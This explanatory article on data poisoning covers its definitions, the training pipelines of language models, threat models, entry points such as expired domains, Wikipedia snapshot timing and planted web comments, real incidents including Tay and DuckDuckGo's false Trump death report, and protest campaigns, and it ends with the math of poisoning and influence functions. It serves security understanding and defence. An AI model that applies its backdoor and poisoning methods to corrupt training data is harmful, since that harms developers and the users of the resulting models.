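# Poisoning attacks on training data and what they do to the learned model

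## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Some writers call it pollution. A model learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, so an attacker who can alter the examples can change the behaviour without changing the code. Researchers have mounted poisoning attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

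### Training as a function

Training takes in data and gives out a model:

model = A(D)

D is the training data and A is the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a model. Poisoning replaces D with a doctored set D′ and leaves A unchanged, so the developer runs the usual procedure and gets A(D′) instead of A(D). *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses the same form with different letters and treats poisoning as a game. The defender picks the algorithm first, and the attacker, who is assumed to know it, then picks a way to corrupt the data.

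D′ may hold items that the attacker added, or existing items that the attacker changed. Both are called poisoned examples, and the rest are clean. The number of poisoned examples is the poison count, and their share of the data is the poison rate. The count and the rate can give very different impressions of the same attack. For example, a thousand poisoned pages are a tenth of a collection of ten thousand pages, but a millionth of a collection of a billion.

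In supervised learning, the simplest case, each item in D pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model ought to give. For a spam filter the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". Training also needs a measure of how wrong the model is. That measure is the loss, a number that is usually zero when the model's output matches the label and grows as the two move apart. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the output for input x and y is the label. The algorithm then looks for the model with the smallest total loss:

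A(D) = the f that minimises Σ loss(f(x), y), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

Many algorithms add a penalty for complicated models, which keeps them from fitting every quirk of the data.

A neural network has too many adjustable numbers, called weights, for anyone to solve this problem directly, so the algorithm reduces the loss in small steps. It takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. Neither the formula nor the algorithm distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, so both contribute to the sum and to the weight updates.

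Suppose a spam filter works by counting words. Its training set has 200 messages containing the word "invoice", 10 of them spam, so it treats the word as 5% likely to mean spam. An attacker then gets another 190 spam messages containing "invoice" into the training set. The figure rises to 200 out of 390, or 51%, and real invoices start landing in the junk folder, even though the algorithm calculated the figure correctly from the data it had.

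Developers check a model on held-out test data, which are examples set aside before training. A good score is evidence about future performance only if future inputs resemble the data they collected. Researchers call this the stationarity assumption, and as Barreno and colleagues point out, attackers can easily break it once they control some of the data. The test set may also be poisoned. If the developers drew it from the same poisoned collection, a model that has learned the attacker's errors will be scored as correct when it repeats them.

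### Availability and integrity

An availability attack makes the model perform so badly overall that it is no longer useful, while an integrity attack causes particular wrong behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally.

Barreno and colleagues give a spam-filter example of each. In the availability case, the attacker sends spam padded with words that are common in ordinary email. When the filter's owner trains on these messages as spam, the filter starts to associate those words with spam and block legitimate mail. The owner may well switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's spam through.

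In the integrity case, the attacker wants to get one sales campaign past the filter. Before the campaign starts, the attacker sends harmless-looking messages that use the same words in a different order. A pitch for watches might become "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two texts, so if it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will also pass the pitch. It will still catch everyone else's spam. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is harder with words that strongly indicate spam.

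Older papers distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that lets something harmful through and an availability attack as one that blocks something harmless, so training a filter to reject one competitor's message would count as an availability attack. This distinction works for a detector, which can be wrong in only two ways, but has no clear meaning for a model that writes text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead classifies attacks by how broadly they affect the model. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs, while integrity poisoning changes its behaviour on a small set, which would include blocking one competitor's message.

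Breadth is also the more useful test for a defender because it affects whether anyone will notice the attack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures such as accuracy. An integrity attack can leave those figures almost unchanged.

Integrity attacks come in two forms. A targeted attack changes the model's output on chosen inputs or subjects, and the attacker does not need to act after training. A backdoor attack uses poisoned data to teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an image patch that the attacker chooses. The NIST taxonomy lists privacy as a third goal, where the attacker wants the system to leak restricted information. For generative models, it adds the goal of bypassing the owner's limits on use.

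### How a language model learns

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns from general text, much of which developers collect from the public web. No human labels this text. The correct answer at each position is the token that comes next, so whoever wrote the text also wrote the labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficient amount of training text for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion tokens.

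Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant or an agent. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate these stages with the pipeline used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and the broad outline of that pipeline still applies.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model on example prompts paired with desired responses. These datasets are small compared with the pretraining text and of much higher quality. Preference training then uses judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on those judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the original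 model.

That last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use it without human preferences on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass tests. In both cases, the model generates part of its own training data. An attacker can tamper with the prompts, the tasks, or any judgements used to score the responses.

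In the notation above, training becomes a chain of stages. Pretraining computes M₁ = A₁(D₁), fine-tuning starts from that model and computes M₂ = A₂(M₁, D₂), and so on. Each stage has its own data, data suppliers and training method. The effect of poison in D₁ has to survive all later stages. An attacker who poisons the last stage avoids this problem, but has to get data into a smaller and more closely watched collection.

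### What falls outside the term

People use "poisoning" loosely for attacks that need different remedies, which wastes defenders' time. An attack is data poisoning if the attacker changed the model by changing its training data.

An attacker using adversarial inputs leaves the training data and the finished model unchanged, and alters an input until the output is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and mention altered stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. Backdoor attacks involve both poisoning and altered inputs, since the attacker must poison the training data and later place the trigger in an input.

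Prompt injection also targets a finished model. The attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read while it is in use, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data through a single channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, so removing the malicious text from the input ends the problem, whereas deleting a poisoned document after training does not undo what the model learned from it.

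Much of the confusion about data poisoning comes from false pages that a search tool fetches. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, August 2026) described online groups that spread misinformation for language models to pick up, and that once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One of these groups, on Reddit, had 46,000 followers within months of its creation. An error like this requires no training if the summary draws on pages that the system looks up when a user asks the question. The same posts become data poisoning when a developer collects them for the next model's training set. One false page can therefore do both kinds of harm at different times, and removing it from the search index prevents only the first.

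An attacker may also skip the data and edit the model's weights directly, which is usually called model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues find it mostly in supply chains, where a developer downloads a model that someone else has tampered with, and in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send their changes to a central server. They also classify a customer's use of a fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals as a case of model control. The literature does not always separate attacks on data from attacks on models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, includes the case in which a victim outsources all of the training to a dishonest contractor, who can then alter both the data and the training procedure. Someone who receives a bad model may be unable to tell which was attacked. The distinction matters a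 good deal to someone who runs their own pipeline, because checking the training data does not protect against downloaded weights that have already been tampered with.

Poisoning also differs from honest mistakes. Every large dataset contains wrong labels, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, list innocent causes such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable communication equipment. A learner that copes with these mistakes may still fail against a little poison, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, while an attacker chooses errors that all push the same way. According to the summary of known results in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, at any rate below one half. If an adversary picks the errors, the lowest error rate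 any algorithm can achieve is roughly the share of corrupted examples.

### A short history

The theory of data poisoning predates the attacks. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out a mathematical model of learning from examples, and in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) he extended it to corrupted examples. Each example has a fixed chance of being corrupted, and a corrupted example can be anything, including one chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's internal state. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions was possible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li, in work that first appeared in 1988, largely confirmed this by proving limits on the share of malicious examples that any learner can tolerate. They also drew a more optimistic conclusion, that some algorithms can compensate for errors of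 any kind if that share is reliably kept small.

Working attacks came from computer security, where criminals often supplied the data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known one to 2006. It targeted a system that monitored network traffic and derived signatures, which are patterns a filter can use to recognise worms (programs that spread themselves from machine to machine). Researchers fed the system fake suspicious traffic so that it derived the wrong signatures. Another group showed in the same year that a worm's author could plant irrelevant features in early copies. The system then treated those features as essential to the worm, so later copies without them got past the filter.

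The same year, Barreno, Nelson and three colleagues (2006) introduced terms for two kinds of attack in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. "Causative" attacks, which include poisoning, influence the training data, while "exploratory" attacks probe the finished system for weaknesses. They also warned that a system that keeps learning while in use gives an attacker repeated chances to steer it, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. In 2008, four of the five were among the researchers who poisoned SpamBayes, a real spam filter, and made it block legitimate mail. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended the research from security tools to a standard general-purpose classifier.

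The term "pollution attack" comes from a related problem, the manipulation of personalised results. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) built web pages that made a visitor's browser send false clicks to YouTube, Amazon or Google without the visitor's knowledge. The clicks entered that person's history and shifted the service's personalised results in the attacker's favour. On new YouTube accounts, the researchers managed to promote videos from all 100 channels they tried. The attack corrupted one user's profile, which the service uses to rank that user's results, rather than the training set of a model that everyone shares. The term has since been used increasingly for attacks on training sets as well.

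Deep learning brought larger datasets, with more of the data coming from strangers. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users, picked up offensive statements from them. A year later, BadNets introduced the backdoor, using image classifiers that made errors when a small patch appeared in the picture. Researchers have since applied targeted attacks and backdoors to language models during pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a spam filter in 2008 had to get mail into one organisation's training set, but the author of a public web page may now reach every developer who collects it.

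## Working out who could alter the data, and where

Almost anyone could alter some part of a dataset collected from the web, so a developer has to narrow down the possible attackers before deciding what to protect. Security engineers do this by writing a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Writing a threat model

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what the developer should test for. A protester who wants a model withdrawn needs an availability attack. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products needs a targeted attack, which testers may miss unless they ask the chatbot about those products.

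Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model. A gray-box attacker is in between and may know the design but not the weights. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but researchers often assume it to find out how bad an attack could get.

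An attacker's resources include time and accounts as well as money. Buying lapsed web addresses may cost less than $100, while a campaign against a spam filter takes many accounts and has to last until the filter is next retrained.

The last part is what changes the attacker can make to the data. An attacker may be able to add new items, edit existing ones, or change their labels without changing the inputs. Many attackers can do only one of these. Someone who takes over a website can replace a photograph on it, but cannot change the caption that a dataset's maintainer copied a year earlier. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a label limit, and clean-label attacks are designed to work under it. They consider these attacks more realistic than those that need false labels, though clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. The limit matters little in pretraining, which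 uses no separate labels.

A backdoor attacker also needs access to the finished model's inputs. Anyone can type to a public chatbot, but this requirement may rule out most outsiders when a model reads only a factory's own sensors.

A complete threat model can be short. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants a language model to make particular claims to its users or to perform worse. This attacker can use the web like anyone else, automate the posting of comments, and run any data filters that developers have released. The attacker cannot see the training data, code or weights, and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. A team can check a description like this against its own pipeline line by line. If the team also trains on users' ratings, it needs a second threat model for an attacker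 with a user account.

### Entry points

The table lists the main places where poisoned examples can get in, and what an attacker can do at each.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Power over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | Add; edit pages they control |
| Datasets distributed as lists of links | Whoever controls a listed address when someone downloads from it | Edit the content, but not the label |
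| Wikis | Any editor | Add and edit, until someone reverts the change |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Relabel; sometimes add |
| Hired annotators | The workers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Relabel; add, if the job includes writing examples |
| Customers' fine-tuning data | The customer, and anyone whose text the customer collects | Add, edit and relabel |
| Model-written data | Anyone who has influenced the model or its prompts | Add, indirectly |
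| Insiders | Staff and contractors with write access | Add, edit, relabel and delete |

Attackers target user feedback because anyone can submit it and developers often use it as labels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) drew on experience defending Google's services and told developers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized". In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. A model trained on those ratings would have learned from poisoned labels. Developers can measure this exposure by estimating what share of the training data one group of accounts could supply, and Bursztein recommends keeping that share small.

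Hired annotators are far fewer than users, so each has more influence over the data. If 20 people share the work of judging 50,000 pairs of responses for preference training, each supplies 2,500 judgements, or 5% of the data. An outsider would struggle to control close to 5% of a web crawl. An annotator who wants to favour one company or political view can also plausibly attribute biased judgements to taste, since preference judgements are partly a matter of taste.

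When a customer fine-tunes a model on its own data, any poison usually stays in that customer's copy. It can spread to other customers if the provider pools their data to train a shared model. The customer may not have written the data itself. If a company fine-tunes on old support tickets, for example, anyone who submitted one could have poisoned the data.

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data or to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test what rewriting does to poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of it into documents that had passed every filter, then had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%, and a claim that one company was better than its competitor in 65.3%. The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger meant to produce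 them. The answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes odd-looking strings much better than it removes false claims, and the remaining claims are harder to trace to a source because they are now in the model's wording.

Insiders can avoid most of these obstacles. They may be able to change data after the filters have run, and an outsider who steals an employee's password gains the same access. A useful measure of this risk is the number of people who can write to the dataset between the last check and the start of training. Some of them may also be able to change the training code, which inspecting the data would not reveal.

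### Links and snapshots in 2023

Most early research assumed that the attacker had already got poisoned examples into the dataset, and studied their effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get them in. They found two weaknesses that would let an attacker do so without most of the guesswork.

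Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, and users download the images themselves. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The buyer controls what later users download, while the list and its captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

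In each of the ten datasets examined, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. New datasets were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images.

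This kind of attack works only if people still download the data. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every image request, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such small amounts of poisoned data mattered, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged because a real attacker couldn't alter them. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had intended. In a second test, they tried to make an image safety filter flag a harmless picture and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

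They also checked whether someone had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found none in LAION-400M and one in another dataset, which belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

The second weakness concerns Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies the page before they do, the vandalised version stays in that snapshot permanently. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues used the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this predictability. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from their prediction errors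 and 18 months of editing history that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

That figure assumes one malicious edit to every article, but rate limits and bans would stop an attacker long before they had edited them all. It is easier to use as a success rate, with about 65 of every 1,000 malicious edits reaching the snapshot. The rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across 35 other languages, 22 of which were easier to poison than English. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which adds to the risk.

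How much this matters depends on the mix of training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text, according to Graf and colleagues.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that let a downloader reject an image if it has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes did not become standard practice, and three large datasets released after the study's first version had none. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure. The prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, so anyone still training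 from an old list of links would need to measure them again.

### Getting a comment into a training set

Expired domains and wikis account for a small part of a modern pretraining set. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, and these come from a huge range of sites that an attacker does not own. Many such sites let visitors leave comments, however. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in the training data, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It splits the journey into three steps and multiplies the chances of success:

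P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(curation keeps the page)

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection of late 2025 and found comment systems on 3.4%.

The second step is text extraction, in which software strips out menus, adverts and code and keeps the readable text. The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything on real websites. In stored copies of pages, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software that the makers of Dolma 3 used, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

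Curation then removed most of the pages. Simple rules on things such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of them. Checks for English text passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% of the pages survived all three steps. The survival rate was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, for pages with their original comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the planted comments. Having a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve survival.

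The whole chain comes to:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get n documents into the training set, an attacker has to try about n ÷ 0.0013 pages. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250, which was enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier pretraining experiment, so the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

The figure of 190,000 randomly chosen pages may make the attack look harder than it is, because only 3.4% of them, or about 6,500, would have a comment system. An attacker who targeted only those pages would need to post about 6,500 comments, which automated spam could easily do.

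The estimate also understates or leaves out some of the obstacles an attacker would face. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted posts from people without an account. They tested live posting only on websites they had set up themselves with default settings, so the 0.13% does not account for moderators or server-side spam protection. The sampled pages were also all in Common Crawl already, whereas a real attacker would need the crawler to return after the comment was posted and before anyone deleted it. Finally, the curation figure describes one open pipeline, and private developers may filter more or less strictly.

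Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to place that much, so the comparison gives a sense of how much of the web is exposed but is a poor guide to what one person could achieve.

Poisoning is a greater risk for some groups than for others. Graf and colleagues note that in languages with little text online, an attacker may need far fewer posts to make up a noticeable share of it. Developers who publish their data sources and filters also give attackers more information, though whether this leads to better attacks is unknown.

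The same method showed that automated advertising was a poor route into the data, even though it lets outsiders pay to put content on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, and advertising networks use scripts to fetch the adverts. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advert. Graf and colleagues then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advert in a separate frame, outside the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, all of it either suggestions generated by Google or stray code. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other adverts that a site's owner approves, so the result does not apply to those.

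### What has happened in practice

Reports of real attacks often fail to separate a model that learned something false from one that had just read it.

Microsoft's Tay is the clearest public example of users corrupting a model that learned from them. Vassilev and colleagues say that Microsoft updated the chatbot in real time from its Twitter conversations and took it down after less than 24 hours. They count it as the first real-world poisoning attack. They attribute the failure to training, but do not separate what Tay learned from what users got it to repeat.

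VirusTotal is a service that checks files for malware. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. The service updated its classifier continuously from new samples, so this case also suggests that the attack worked through the training data.

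There is good evidence that attackers tried to poison the training data for Gmail's spam filter, but little evidence of what effect they had. Bursztein reported at least four large efforts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". The NIST taxonomy places the attacks at around the time of Tay, in 2016, and describes attackers sending millions of emails. Bursztein's account is more direct, but it doesn't show that the filter got worse.

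Poison Fountain began in January 2026. It offers website owners links to a source of faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the code contains logic errors and other bugs meant to damage models trained on it. It was unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could easily remove the material. Landymore described no effect on any model or search tool, so the campaign is evidence only of intent.

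The Reddit group r/poisonai did produce a visible error, DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death. Everything known about the case suggests that the error came from search retrieval rather than training. DuckDuckGo's help page explains that the feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* entry records that the false answer cited a fabricated article next to an unrelated one from ABC News, and that the company said the tool had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. The timing also fits retrieval, since the posts gave the date of death as June 7, 2026, and the answer was in the news by June 25. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, noted that DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so the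 company could hardly have fixed the error by retraining them.

Even so, the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, treats the case as data poisoning. Reddit has taken no action against the group, which a spokesperson told AdNews was "clearly satire". A human reader would probably agree, but a crawler may collect the posts without anything that marks them as a joke. It is not known whether the posts have changed any model's weights.

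The same confusion surrounds a test by the BBC journalist Germain, who published a made-up article ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes Germain as saying that leading chatbots were repeating the claims less than 24 hours later. A new round of pretraining would take far longer, which suggests that the chatbots had looked the article up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain also described health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. This kind of manipulation may need very little text. 404 Media's *AI Search* quotes research in which AI agents fairly consistently produced spam after retrieving 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia.

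### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly and consider it justified. The organisers of Poison Fountain say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member of the project told *The Register* that its participants work for major US AI companies. Landymore reports that they doubt regulation can solve the problem, because the technology has already spread around the world, and that they see poisoned data as one of the few weapons left.

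Others object mainly to how AI companies get their data. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* quotes Aaron, who runs a site that feeds crawlers worthless text. Aaron hopes that wasting AI companies' money will push them to ask permission before they collect people's work, or to pay for it. Schurter's *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (2026) reports that the Reddit users had the more modest aim of drawing attention to AI's problems. An embarrassing search result serves that aim as well as a damaged model does.

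A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion, argued that the protests will not work because many recent gains came from reinforcement learning and better ways of running models, which poisoned web pages would not affect. This is only partly right, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and the resulting model could inherit its faults. A stronger practical objection is that developers can go back to copies of the web from before the campaign began. They would miss newer material but keep what their models could already do.

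Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are willing to tolerate some poisoning because they get so much else from Reddit, such as vocabulary and jargon. Ford also saw little practical difference between the poison groups and brands that fill the web with text to improve what chatbots say about them. If that is right, a developer should expect far more of this material from marketers than from activists, and marketers have no reason to announce it.

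Critics also worry that poisoning will hurt people it wasn't aimed at. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Someone who publishes poisoned code cannot choose which crawlers collect it or who later uses the models. The largest companies can afford the most careful filtering, so a university group or a small developer may suffer more than the firms the protesters targeted. If a damaged model writes faulty software, the people who use that software are the first to be harmed.

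Some people also object that traps for crawlers waste electricity. Aaron answers that AI companies will "boil the planet" with or without the traps, and that resistance might discourage enough investment to reduce the companies' energy use. That reduction depends on the traps costing companies enough to change their plans, but the traps increase electricity use as soon as they catch a crawler.

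## How the algorithm and the data together decide the damage

A developer cannot predict how much harm a poisoning attack would do just from the number of poisoned examples an attacker could add to a dataset. The same ten examples can ruin one model and barely change another trained on the same data.

### One dataset, two learners

Suppose each input is a single number, and a training set has 100 examples of class A scattered around 0 and 100 examples of class B scattered around 10. A nearest-mean classifier averages each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average, so its boundary falls at about 5. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all the examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Both work well on clean data.

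An attacker now adds ten points at 110, all labelled A, which makes the poison rate just under 5%. The mean of class A becomes

(100 × 0 + 10 × 110) ÷ 110 = 10

The poisoned points give both classes the same mean, so the nearest-mean classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. The nearest-neighbour classifier still works, because the poisoned points are the closest ones only for inputs above about 60, and real inputs never get near that.

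A different attack reverses the result. The attacker wants one B input, at 10.3, to be classified as A, and adds a single A-labelled point beside it. The nearest-neighbour classifier then labels the input A. If it took a majority vote among the five nearest points, the attacker would need to add three. The nearest-mean classifier barely changes, because the mean of A moves from 0 to about 0.1 and the boundary from 5 to 5.05.

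A few extreme points are enough for an availability attack on the first learner, and one well-placed point is enough for a targeted attack on the second, so neither is more robust in general.

The data matter as much as the algorithm. If class B's values had been around 1,000, the ten points at 110 would have moved the nearest-mean boundary from 500 to 505 and changed no predictions. If the developer had rejected every value outside the range from −5 to 15, ten poisoned points could have raised class A's mean to only about 1.4.

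Statisticians measure an estimator's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate as far as an attacker likes. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because one bad point is enough, and that point's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For example, an attacker can move the mean of 100 points at 0 to any value M by adding one point at 101 × M.

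The median, or middle value, is much harder to move. After the attacker adds ten points at 110, the median of class A lies between the 55th and 56th of the clean points, about an eighth of a standard deviation above where it was. It stays there even if the attacker moves the ten points out to a million. To move the median arbitrarily far, the attacker must add about as many points as there are clean ones, so its breakdown point is 50%. No reasonable estimator of a typical value can do better, because once the bad points are in the majority, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which group is the real one.

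A high breakdown point prevents an attacker from moving an estimate without limit, but the attacker can still move it far enough to do damage. At a poison rate of 40%, an attacker can move the median by about one standard deviation, which may be enough to change one borderline case. Models with many weights also have no single obvious median, and the substitutes for it are part of robust training.

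### A problem inside a problem

In the example above, the attacker could work out the best poison by hand. In general, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another:

choose P to maximise harm(f), where f minimises Σ loss(f(x), y) over D and P together

D is the clean data and P is the poison. The learner solves the inner problem by training as usual, and the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds two limits from the threat model. P can contain only a limited number of examples, and each must come from a permitted set, such as images whose pixel values fall within a fixed range.

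How harm is measured depends on the attacker's goal. For an availability attack, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the model's loss on clean validation data, which the attacker tries to raise while the learner lowers the training loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the loss on a chosen input paired with the attacker's label. The attacker and the learner are then both minimising a loss, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out, so the attacker's aim need not conflict with good performance on other inputs.

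The outer problem is hard because the attacker has to train a model to find out how well each choice of P works. Training a neural network for every possible choice would take far too long, so attackers use approximations, and a poor approximation can make a model look safer than it is. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes how the finished model's performance would change with each training example by differentiating through the whole training run. This required altering the training procedure so that its outcome varied smoothly with the data. Using this method to corrupt 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The strongest earlier method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

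A developer who had tested only the earlier attack would have concluded that 2.5% poison was nearly harmless. The damage measured from any attack is a lower limit on the damage possible, so some questions need theory.

### How far a little poison moves a model

When the poison rate is small, influence functions use calculus to approximate the poison's effect on the model without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depends on each data point. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

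Let θ stand for all the model's weights, C(θ) for its average loss on the clean data and P(θ) for its average loss on the poison. If the poison rate is ε, training minimises

(1 − ε) C(θ) + ε P(θ)

Call the weights that clean training would have found θ₀. At the bottom of a smooth curve the gradient, written ∇, is zero. Clean training therefore gives ∇C(θ₀) = 0, and poisoned training gives

(1 − ε) ∇C(θ) + ε ∇P(θ) = 0

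For weights close to θ₀, the clean gradient is roughly H(θ − θ₀), where H measures how sharply the clean loss curves. The poison's gradient is roughly its value at θ₀, called g. Substituting these and dropping everything smaller than ε leaves H(θ − θ₀) + εg ≈ 0, or

θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

The left side is the shift in the weights. On the right, ε is the poison rate, and doubling it doubles the shift. The gradient g shows how the poison's loss would change if the clean model's weights changed. It is close to zero for examples the clean model already fits, so these have little effect on the weights, but examples the model gets badly wrong can have a large effect. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights towards a lower loss on the poison.

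H is the Hessian, a table of the clean loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Where the clean loss rises steeply as the weights move, H is large and its inverse, H⁻¹, is small, so the clean data keep the weights from moving far. A little poison can move the weights a long way in directions that the clean data barely constrain, because H is small there and H⁻¹ is large. Koh and Liang observed this in their experiments, where the attack altered a training image in a direction in which the other images varied little.

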